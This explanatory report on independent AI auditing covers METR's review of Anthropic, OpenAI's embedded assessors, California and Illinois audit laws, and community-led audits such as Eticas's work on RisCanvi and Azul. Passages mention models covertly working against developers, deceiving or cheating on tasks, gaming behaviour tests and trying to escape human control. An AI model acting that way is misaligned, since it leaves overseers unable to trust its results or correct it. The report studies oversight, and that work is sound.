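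METR had negotiated some protection against this. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

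Despite the redactions, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The findings also had consequences outside Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes researchers' concern about how close companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI on its own, and calls for new regulation.

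In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can act as a check on Anthropic at all, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

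Accountants would call these ties a familiarity threat, which METR's policy of refusing company money does not address. After Gyges wrote, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. That disagreement is evidence that the ties did not decide the result in that case, but it is weaker evidence about future cases. A bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor for a bad report, but Anthropic could stop working with METR, and its response to a much more critical report is still untested.

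### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The details below come from the company and the assessors, partly as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
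|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by earning rewards), with a separate test of its monitoring planned | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its behaviour |
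| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models | Training runs, to help monitor and debug them | The internals of models |

All four projects concern what models do during training and internal use. METR sets its own priorities within its chosen run. Goodfire's main readers, by contrast, are OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well be useful, but Goodfire would face a self-review threat if it later judged a model it had helped to debug.

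The terms at the two companies compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Agreed separately for each assessor; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Scope | Assessments of risk, including how far AI speeds up the company's research | The behaviour of models, and the safeguards on them, during training and internal use |
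| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information, and METR may disclose that it did | OpenAI may ask for redactions; Apollo and Transluce may explain how these affected their conclusions |
| Delay | Anthropic checks the text before publication | OpenAI receives Transluce's report in advance, and may ask assessors to delay publication |
| Veto | None over METR's reports | No general veto, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
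| Payment | None; METR uses the companies' models free of charge | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security checks are reasonable, but a company that can reject individuals could also keep out the assessors it finds most inconvenient.

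The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and inside access is valuable largely because it covers models the public cannot test. Brundage and colleagues warn against "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Under the ban, the assessors might find the riskier system and be unable to tell the public.

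Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to it. This is better than leaving every decision to the managers under review, but the committee is part of the organisation that controls OpenAI, not an outside regulator. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These rights make an auditee's influence visible, unlike a confidential contract such as HireVue's. Readers who learn that key evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less, though they still cannot check it.

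The Transluce pilot is probably closest to AAL-1 on the assurance scale, with some AAL-2 material such as the company's written safety arguments. METR's work at Anthropic looks more like AAL-2. Neither reaches AAL-3, because the public terms don't give either evaluator the authority to examine whatever systems and decisions it chooses.

### Talking to staff

An engineer can tell an evaluator about things the records leave out, such as a test the company never ran. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to do so. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

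Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

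There is a case for some of this, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and a company should be able to correct factual errors. But the confirmation rule also lets the company withhold a true statement that the assessors cannot prove another way. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

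Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators, because an engineer who shares a worry could be accused of leaking confidential information. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow them, would reduce this risk. Engineers could check beforehand whether a conversation was allowed, and the company could still protect real secrets. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers.

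### What American law adds

Everything described so far depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its pilots as part of meeting the same accord. Each company decides how to keep its own promises. Several safety researchers think Altman's September pledge had already narrowed by November.

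States have started to pass laws. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes:

- **SB 813** creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", which can assess AI models and systems.
- **AB 1405** sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

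Together, the laws are meant to support checks on whether AI complies with state law, so the harms an auditor considers will depend largely on what other California laws prohibit or require. Those laws already regulate automated decisions and AI-generated content, and they require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices. The checks could therefore in principle cover the hiring tool as well as a frontier model.

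Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, requires major developers of frontier AI to have an independent third-party audit every year. The law does not cover a small vendor of hiring software, even if its program runs on a frontier model.

A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, and an annual audit requirement stops companies from skipping audits, but neither determines who chooses and pays the auditor. If a developer can pick any registered auditor and negotiate the fee, it can still look for a lenient one, as factories in Gujarat could among certified auditors. The rules on appointment and payment will therefore matter at least as much as the standards for joining the register.

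There are several federal proposals, but in September Newsom was still calling on Washington to pass national rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, surveyed the field that month in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Some supporters of third-party assessment want private organisations to certify models against particular requirements. Others prefer one independent testing body, or a government agency that approves systems before release.

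Some evaluators doubt that anyone can yet do the audits such laws demand. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A company may report good results on a behaviour test because training taught the model to game it.

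Cotra therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards. This is a strong objection to relying on an auditor's private judgement. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because readers know roughly what accounting rules require. When METR publishes an opinion without its best evidence, readers have no comparable rules to rely on, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

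But some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, so publishing all of it is unrealistic. One compromise is to show the redacted material to a second team that neither the company nor the first auditor chose. That team could report whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether each redaction was necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AAL-3, where an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

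### Which harms the audits cover

CDT mainly criticises what auditors look for. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the main ways risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

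Audits of frontier AI could repeat this mistake on a larger scale. A company might pass a demanding assessment of whether its models try to escape human control, then use the result to reassure people about its products in general. The assessment would not help someone whom a chatbot had encouraged to self-harm. It could even make their complaint harder to pursue if a court or regulator took the result as proof that the company had been careful.

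There are reasonable arguments for a narrow scope. Losing control of an AI system could be irreversible, while an employer can still interview a wrongly rejected applicant later. Few people have the skills to examine a frontier model's training, and a team of six cannot study everything. Narrow questions also tend to get clearer answers, a point Raji and colleagues made about audit criteria.

The best argument is that if a company will admit only a few evaluators, it makes sense for them to study what outsiders cannot see. Researchers need inside access to watch a reinforcement learning run, whereas they can test for discrimination without it by sending paired applications.

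This argument has limits, because the best evidence of some everyday harms is also inside the company. A developer may have records of how often users become emotionally dependent on its chatbot, or of complaints that the company closed without investigating. Brundage and colleagues include such harms in their proposed audit scope. They accept that a single audit may focus on one area, provided that the audits together cover the whole scope.

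OpenAI's pilots do not meet that condition yet. Each has a defensible focus, but the four overlap heavily on whether models behave as their developer intends, and none has emotional dependence or discrimination as its main subject. The vendor of the hiring tool could build its product on an OpenAI model and truthfully tell the supermarket that four outside organisations had been given inside access to OpenAI, even though none of them had been asked to find out how the model scores applicants who write modestly about themselves.

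## Community input on social and cultural effects

An auditor who wants to know how the hiring tool scores people who write modestly about themselves could start by talking to some of them. They belong to an affected community, a group of people whom a system affects, whether or not they use it. For example, the supermarket's staff use the hiring tool, but it also affects rejected applicants, who never use it. Community input means any part that affected people take in an audit, from giving testimony to choosing the criteria or leading the work.

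### Facts, judgements and consent

Affected people can supply facts about what happens to them. A rejected applicant might explain that her parents taught her never to boast, so she wrote "I helped in a shop" when she had actually run it. The auditor can check whether modest wording lowers scores by sending the tool pairs of applications that describe the same experience, one modestly and one confidently. If both versions get the same score, her modesty was not the reason for her rejection.

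Affected people can also judge what counts as harm. If the modest versions do score lower, the vendor might say that confidence is useful in a shop and that anyone can learn to write a better application. Applicants might answer that the tool makes people give up good manners to get a job stacking shelves. No test can settle this disagreement, because it is about what matters, and skill with statistics gives an auditor no special authority on that.

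Applicants might accept that a hiring tool is accurate but still not consent to a machine deciding who gets an interview. They might also refuse to give the auditor their data.

Different kinds of community input are easy to confuse. A vendor that makes its scores more accurate has not answered applicants who object to machine scoring. A company that asks ten people to comment on a questionnaire and then announces that the community supports its product is claiming consent that nobody gave. Even an individual's consent can be doubtful. Azul, a tool from the insurer Zurich, scans customers' faces through a webcam and quotes them a price for life insurance. According to *Invisible No More* (2023), a report by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, Azul treats a click on a button labelled "More Information" as agreement to the use of the customer's image and biometric data.

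### Effects that output tests miss

Social and cultural effects are changes to groups, languages, customs, institutions and relations that no single user's error rate captures. If most large employers buy hiring tools that score self-promotion highly, schools may start training teenagers to write that way, and a community's habit of modesty will become a handicap. An auditor could measure every applicant's score correctly without noticing this change.

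Some AI errors are visible only to people who know a culture well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four workshops with 22 educators in Hawai'i on how AI misrepresents culture. A chatbot's description of a Hawaiian custom could be fluent and polite enough to pass standard automatic tests and still be wrong. If no one familiar with the custom has checked the description, pupils may learn the wrong version as part of their own history.

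Output tests also miss people who never receive an output. Sharanya Shanmugam, a researcher at Singapore Management University, warned that vulnerable people may struggle with AI-driven systems for social services, according to the University of Notre Dame. Someone who gives up halfway through a benefits form leaves no decision for an auditor to test. Similarly, an auditor with 10,000 applications to the supermarket learns nothing about people who closed the page when they read that a machine would score them.

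Other concerns have little to do with accuracy. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) names Indigenous data sovereignty and insecure work as two concerns that discussions of auditing still neglect. Indigenous data sovereignty is Indigenous peoples' claim to govern data about themselves. Even if a speech recognition system transcribed an Indigenous language perfectly, speakers of the language could object that the developer used their recordings without permission.

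Output tests become useful once someone has described a social or cultural effect to test for, so much of the value of community input comes from giving auditors better hypotheses. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum observe in *Community-led AI Audits* that audits often cover only the hypotheses that auditors think to test.

### From testimony to leadership

Affected people can take a smaller or larger part in an audit. The table starts with the smallest.

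| Form of input | What rejected applicants might do in the hiring audit | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Describe their experience in interviews | Their own account |
| Data donation | Hand over their applications and results | Whether to share their data |
| Joint design | Write the modest applications that the auditor will test | Part of the method |
| Choosing criteria | Decide that modest wording must not lower a score | What counts as a failure |
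| Leadership | Choose the tool to audit, appoint the auditor and decide how to use the results | The audit as a whole |

The right form of community input depends on what the audit needs from people. Interviews can supply facts. For judgements about harm, people need some say over the criteria, and asking for consent means little unless people can stop what they refuse. More participation is not always better, because an applicant may be glad to give an hour's interview but not want to run a six-month project.

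Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank seven audit methods by how much direct participation they involve. The "experimental user" method ranks first. Community members help design the tests and carry them out under set conditions. Crowdsourcing, in which people donate records of their ordinary use of a system, ranks second, and ethnography, which relies on observation and interviews, ranks third. In the fourth method, the auditor compares a system's predictions with what later happened, sometimes using records that a community has kept. In the other three, auditors use fake accounts, collect data automatically from a website or read source code, and communities mostly advise and observe.

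People in the European Union can obtain some of the evidence themselves, because data protection law gives them a right to a copy of their personal data. A hundred rejected applicants could each request their data and pass it to an auditor, even if the vendor refused to cooperate.

In a user-led audit, ordinary users do much of the investigation. *WeAudit* (Deng, 2025) presents a system in which people compare the outputs of generative AI, discuss what they notice, and report possible harms for others to verify. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites cases where everyday users found serious flaws in search engines, review sites and translation tools. It also cites a 2021 public challenge in which Twitter invited users to find biases in its image-cropping program.

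User-led audits suit products that anyone can try repeatedly. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and usually cannot change the application to see what happens. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also object that these audits shift the work onto individuals, who may not have the technical knowledge to build a case. People with poor internet access may not be able to take part.

### The proposal from Singapore

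In *Auditing AI for Whom?*, Zhang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) propose making community input a regular part of AI audits in Singapore. They argue that Western regulation tends to focus on individual rights and freedoms, while Asian cultures give priority to collective understandings of benefit and harm. They think this supports community-centred audits as a way to build trust in a "smart city", where AI is part of many everyday services. Singapore Management University (2021) had already announced a research programme that included a similar idea, "Kampong Ethics". Named after the Malay word for a village, it aimed to base AI on relationships of trust within communities.

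The contrast between Asian and Western cultures is too broad, and the proposal does not depend on it. The four-fifths rule in US employment law compares groups, and people in Western countries also make collective claims to Indigenous data sovereignty. A collective understanding of benefit can also be the majority's. Most people in a city might think a hiring tool fair even if it gave lower scores to speakers of a minority language. An auditor who asks what "the community" thinks therefore needs to know whose views that includes.

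Under the proposal, external auditors would work with a company's internal auditors and use community feedback to check the internal assessment. For example, the vendor's team might report that the hiring tool treats all applicants alike. The external auditor would ask rejected applicants about this, learn about the modest writers, and ask the vendor to test for the problem.

Discussing a company's internal assessment with applicants is a practical way to catch harms the company overlooked, but the discussion starts from the company's questions. If the assessment covers only age and sex, the discussion may never get to writing style. The external auditor could reduce this risk by interviewing applicants before showing them the assessment.

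In August 2023 the researchers held a roundtable with experts from industry, government, universities, nonprofits and finance to consider whether such audits were feasible. According to the University of Notre Dame, the participants agreed that developers should pay attention to how users feel, but raised practical problems. Technology companies associate the word "audit" with paperwork and rigid rules, and local companies might be hard to persuade. An audit team would also need technical skill, knowledge of regulation and specialised expertise. The participants discussed whether to use incentives or compulsion, and Zhang and colleagues report that optimism remained despite the difficulties.

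A panel of experts is well placed to predict how companies will react, but it is less useful for finding out whether residents would want to take part or which harms they would raise.

The researchers would also like Singapore's guidelines to be legally binding, and suggest making human participation in audits compulsory. The country's Model AI Governance Framework is currently voluntary. Singapore also has no dedicated AI law, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure*, although existing laws cover many of the harms AI can cause. Without a legal duty, the companies with most to fear from community feedback could decline to collect it.

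### Eticas's nine steps

Eticas gives communities a larger role. Its *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) sets out a nine-step method for adversarial audits, and Galdon-Clavell and colleagues, who all work with Eticas, explain what communities do at each step. The table applies the steps to the hiring tool.

| Step | What might happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a system | A job centre tells an auditor that many of its clients get instant rejections from the supermarket |
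| 2. Analyse the context | Rejected applicants describe their experience, and the auditor studies the law and the vendor's public statements |
| 3. Map the stakeholders | Together they list the vendor, the supermarket, its managers and the groups of applicants |
| 4. Assess feasibility | They work out what evidence they can obtain legally |
| 5. Build alliances | A migrants' association and a trade union join the project |
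| 6. Design the method | They agree on the questions and choose to test paired applications |
| 7. Collect data | Volunteers give written consent, then submit the applications |
| 8. Analyse data | The auditor calculates the differences, and applicants help explain them |
| 9. Recommend changes | They publish their findings and say what the vendor and supermarket should do |

In the eighth step, Galdon-Clavell and colleagues want the community to lead the parts of the analysis that depend on its knowledge. The auditor has to explain the technical parts clearly enough for everyone to follow.

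They also recommend planning for what happens after the audit, such as a lawsuit or a campaign to change policy. This is sensible because much of the work in successful campaigns against algorithms came after the audit. But such planning could cast doubt on the auditor's impartiality, since the audit's partners may already want a particular outcome.

Eticas has produced a newer guide for communities, which Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025) describes as a toolkit for people without inside access to a system. Eticas's *Latest News* says the guide's cases come from four countries and nearly a decade of work. How much communities lead varies a lot between Eticas's audits.

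### Face scans and Down syndrome

In Eticas's audit of Azul, 20 people with Down syndrome and 20 people without it used the tool. Azul estimates a customer's age, body mass index and smoking status from their face, then prompts them to confirm the estimates before it quotes a price.

| | People with Down syndrome | People without Down syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 men and 8 women | 9 men and 11 women |
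| Actual ages | 19 to 32 | 19 to 32 |
| Ages estimated by Azul | 5 to 39 | 19 to 47 |
| Average error in age | 7.19 years | 4.45 years |
| Average error in BMI | 3.82 | 2.98 |

Azul was less accurate for the people with Down syndrome. It estimated that a 23-year-old woman was 5 and a 24-year-old woman was 8. Each group had only 20 people, so a few extreme errors have a large effect on the averages. Without those two women, the average age error for people with Down syndrome would be about 6.1 years.

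The audit does not establish that people with Down syndrome would pay more. Eticas writes that Azul tends to overestimate their ages, which could raise their premiums, and reports errors from −14 to +21 years. The highest estimate for this group was 39 and the youngest participant was 19, so Azul cannot have overestimated anyone's age by 21 years. The worst errors that Eticas describes are underestimates. Participants also recorded the prices Azul offered them, but the findings compare only the age estimates.

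The participants with Down syndrome came from Cedown Jerez, an organisation that supports people with the condition. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues say that the trust it had already built with them made recruitment possible. Eticas also interviewed four experts, including an engineer, an activist and a prosecutor, about the effects of AI on people with disabilities. People with Down syndrome mainly supplied their faces and data, so this audit is closer to data donation than to community leadership. With a larger role, they might have raised the more basic question of whether they wanted an insurer to judge their health from their faces at all.

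### Two audits of a prison algorithm

Affected people had more influence on Eticas's audit of RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, harm themselves or commit violence in prison. Officials use it when deciding on parole, short releases and transfers. RisCanvi affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024).

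Eticas had no inside access to RisCanvi. Irídia, a prisoners' rights group, helped it decide whom to approach, gained their trust and conducted interviews. The interviewees included prisoners, lawyers, psychologists and other prison workers. Eticas also compared RisCanvi's risk factors with public data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015.

The interviews showed that the prisoners whose lives RisCanvi affected knew the least about it. Prison workers said they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its estimates. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that staff changed the tool's result in fewer than 5% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an estimate that staff decisions match the algorithm's result at least 95% of the time.

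That figure could mean that RisCanvi is usually right and staff agree with it, or that staff approve whatever it produces. The interviews make the second explanation more plausible, at least for some staff.

Eticas concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable and unfair, but its statistical evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from its interviews. Antonio Andres Pueyo, who led RisCanvi's development, told Desmarais that the tool had changed substantially since 2015 and that it reduces mistaken releases of prisoners who might reoffend.

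A second audit used data from inside the justice department. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) measured how well RisCanvi ranks prisoners by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.85, depending on the outcome and the version of the tool. Dribia considered these comparable to the scores of similar tools elsewhere. It found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but the short version more often missed the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30.

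Dribia also found that, of the prisoners who later reoffended in any way, the full version failed to label 81% as high-risk. This was partly deliberate, because the thresholds are set to limit false alarms, and many of these prisoners may have had a medium rating. Setting the threshold is a judgement about harm, since a low threshold can keep someone in prison unnecessarily and a high one can put the public at risk. Prisoners and victims of crime both have a stake in that choice and may well disagree.

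The two audits mostly addressed different questions, though their findings sound contradictory. Dribia had much better evidence about accuracy, while Eticas learned how people in prisons understood and experienced the tool. A stronger audit would combine Dribia's data with Irídia's interviews.

There is less evidence that such audits change what organisations do. On a page published by Eticas, the Ana Bella Foundation says their joint work contributed to a new version of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to estimate the risk of further gender-based violence. It also credits the audit with helping to save women's lives. This is a partner's testimonial and does not show what the police would have changed without the audit.

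### How well non-experts judge risks

Jackson and colleagues tested whether people without technical training can make sensible judgements about AI. They asked 110 people to assess descriptions of 13 public-sector systems, such as tools for allocating housing and detecting immigration fraud. Participants first watched a short video on AI bias and saw how a fictional social worker had assessed a hiring algorithm. Each person then judged up to three systems.

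Participants rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud, 3.29 for monitoring students' performance and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy production. The differences are reasonable because a false accusation of immigration fraud can do more damage than an inefficient solar farm.

Participants' ratings also rose with "expert" ratings of severity, which came from the researchers themselves. For every extra point the researchers gave a system, participants' ratings rose by an average of only 0.14 points, a weak agreement but one unlikely to be due to chance.

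In 81.5% of responses, people named at least one group that the researchers had listed as at risk. On average, they named about half of the listed groups. They were good at recognising risks related to race and national origin, but often missed those related to age and being a parent. They also named groups that the researchers had not listed for any system, including veterans and people at risk because of their sexual orientation. The researchers counted these as false positives. Some probably were, but if community input is meant to find harms that experts miss, this scoring method could count a harm the researchers had missed as a mistake by the respondent.

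Jackson and colleagues also report that people do not always give priority to the bias they notice. They asked which groups a system might harm and which group its designers should focus on most. Veterans and parents came up more in answers to the first question, while people with low social or economic status came up more in answers to the second. This is plausible, because someone can recognise many possible harms and still think poverty deserves attention first.

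The evidence for this gap is weak. The researchers compared the answers using standardised residuals, which show how far each count is from the count expected if question type made no difference. Values above about 2 or below −2 usually count as notable, but the largest reported was 1.52. The paper also gives no overall result for the statistical test. These findings don't give auditors good reason to conclude that non-experts are bad at setting priorities.

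Age, income, education and membership of a minority group had no significant relationship with the risk ratings. Jackson and colleagues go too far in suggesting that public participation should therefore focus more on discussion than on recruiting a demographically representative group. The participants were paid online workers who may have had no personal stake in the systems, and the researchers acknowledge that these workers were standing in for real communities. A general question about risk would also reveal little of what people learn when a system rejects them.

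### Who speaks for a community

Eticas reached people through established organisations, which is often the only practical way to gain their trust. But an organisation's leaders may disagree with its members, and some people belong to no organisation. No one can speak for every rejected applicant, and most of these applicants do not know that the hiring tool scored them.

An auditor can reduce the problem by recruiting people in several ways. For the hiring tool, they could use the supermarket's records to invite a random sample of rejected applicants, and also interview local organisations. The audit report should state how the auditor chose people, who declined and which groups were missing. It should also describe disagreements instead of reporting only an average. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, stable differences between individuals accounted for about 37% of the variation in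 risk ratings, so another small panel could easily give a different answer.

Representing a group is particularly difficult when information about its members could endanger them. In January 2025, Eticas was auditing whether ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Bolt give worse prices or service to Roma neighbourhoods in Spain. Official records of where Roma people live are incomplete, partly because many Roma distrust government censuses. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which works with Roma communities, supplied a dataset of their locations.

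The auditor needs the data to do this work, but a map of Roma settlements could endanger residents if it leaked. The foundation can decide to share the map, even though the residents would bear the consequences. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend written consent, anonymised data and restricted access. Removing names from a settlement map is not enough, because the location itself identifies the group. The auditor should therefore publish results only for areas large enough to hide individual settlements, and ask residents as well as the foundation what they consider safe.

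### Unpaid work

Community input takes time, and the people who give it often have little money. A consultant who interviews a rejected applicant earns a fee for the hour, while the applicant may lose an hour's wages. If nobody pays participants, the auditors will hear mostly from people with free time and strong opinions.

The obvious solution is to pay participants for their time and cover costs such as travel, childcare and interpretation. A fixed fee that does not depend on what they say answers most of any objection from a vendor that payment buys criticism, just as it does for auditors. If the vendor provides the money, someone else should distribute it, so that participants do not feel obliged to be polite about the product.

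A small community may get the same questions from a university, a regulator and three companies in one year, and paying participants does not solve this problem. Auditors could share earlier testimony if the people who gave it agree, and should tell participants what happened as a result of the last round.

### Consultation as decoration

The most serious objection is that a company may consult people only to look responsible. It can hold a workshop after making every important decision, then publicize the workshop in its annual report. This may be worse than no consultation, because the company can use it to dismiss later complaints. Even sincere consultation can have little effect. Amsterdam, for example, piloted a welfare-screening algorithm despite objections from a council that represented welfare recipients.

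Before the first meeting, an auditor can publish a list of the decisions that participants can still change, which makes empty consultation easier to recognise. Afterwards, whoever makes each decision should reply to every proposal and give reasons for any refusal. Participants should also be free to publish their own statement without the auditor's or the company's approval.

These rules do not force a company to accept what people say, and perhaps it should not always. Rejected applicants may be wrong about the cause of a low score, or may ask for a change that would harm another group. But a company that has to give reasons in public will find it harder to ignore a good argument.

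Consultation can be useful even when the company does not intend to listen. Applicants who describe the problem of modest writing give the auditor something to test, and a journalist or court may later act on the result. The company should not claim that applicants gave consent by supplying this information. If the supermarket has already signed a five-year contract for the tool, applicants can still help change how it scores them, but nobody should describe the meeting as a chance to decide whether to use it.

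## How community input conflicts with the other three principles

When rejected applicants help decide how to test the hiring tool, the auditor may discover harms that nobody else had noticed. But the results become harder to compare with other audits, and the vendor can dismiss them as the complaints of people with a grudge. Some applicants may also be worse off for having taken part.

### How researchers and community groups drifted apart

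Social scientists faced a similar trade-off long before algorithm audits existed. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces audit studies back to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organisations and researchers worked together to measure racial discrimination. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so these groups relied on persuasion, and sometimes met the businesses they had studied to discuss the findings. Residents organised "community self-surveys" and collected the data themselves, with training from researchers. A 1951 manual argued that people trust knowledge more when they have gathered it themselves. In the 1970s, the US housing department paid for large audits in which community groups and local researchers tested how landlords and sellers treated Black people looking for homes. The results influenced federal policy.

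These partnerships later became less common because they took a lot of time and money, and universities gave researchers little reward for them. Social scientists also came to expect tighter statistical control, which is difficult with live testers because two people of the same age and background can still differ in ways nobody can measure. Invented résumés avoided this problem. For the 2004 study of white-sounding and black-sounding names, a few researchers answered over 1,300 job advertisements without needing a community group.

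The new method was more rigorous but gave researchers less information about later stages of hiring and about individual employers. A résumé study usually ends when the employer offers an interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the interview invitation. Many researchers also send the résumés they are comparing to different employers. They can then measure discrimination across a whole labour market but cannot identify the employers responsible, a result that two historians of the method call "villainy without villains". Residents who want a local shop to change its hiring therefore don't get the evidence they need about that shop.

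Most AI auditors examine a particular system and can therefore name the company responsible, but they still have to choose between rigour and participation. In 2019, the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they shared all their assets. Many others reported similar experiences. Nobody had sampled customers systematically or controlled for other differences, but the posts prompted New York's financial regulator to investigate. The regulator eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing.

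Vecchione and colleagues suggest using reports from the public to decide what to test, then running a controlled study. This would work well for the complaint that the hiring tool marks down modest writers, but it would not give applicants any say over how large a difference counts as a failure.

### Local criteria and comparable results

Suppose applicants in one town decide that modest wording must not lower a score, and applicants in another, where seasonal work is common, decide the same about frequent job changes. The same tool could pass in the first town and fail in the second. A supermarket choosing between vendors could not tell from the verdicts whether one tool was better or had been given an easier test.

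Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, argue that people always negotiate standards within particular institutions. They think a formal test can settle whether a system is acceptable only when everyone involved already agrees on the standard and on how to use the system. Uniform criteria can hide disagreement. For example, the auditors of Pymetrics applied the four-fifths criterion to race and sex separately, but not to combinations such as Black women. One of their reasons was that the relevant US regulators did not recognise such combinations, although New York City, San Francisco and Canada explicitly prohibit discrimination against such groups.

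Local audits can go deeper, but they take a lot of work to repeat. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will face new criminal charges, as courts in Broward County, Florida, were using it. The journalists looked at the program's errors, its questions for defendants, mistakes in imported criminal records, and how judges interpreted the scores. Another county might have different problems, so someone would have to redo most of the work there.

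Communities also tend to propose criteria late. Procedural regularity requires the auditor to fix the criteria before seeing any results, but people may not know what to object to until they understand the system. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI. One team struggled to get critical feedback until it explained why it had designed its recommendation system the way it did. Users then began to ask whether they wanted that kind of recommendation at all. If applicants raised a similar question halfway through the hiring audit and the auditor added it to the criteria, the vendor could fairly complain that the test had changed.

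Even when criteria arrive on time, they may be hard to turn into a score. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a team can ignore someone who contradicts everyone else. One interviewee pointed out that in an audit, this person may be the only one who recognises the problem, so a majority vote could hide it. Yet all 12 interviewees said they needed clear numbers to persuade their colleagues. When one interviewee instead offered a complex account of users' experiences, a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive".

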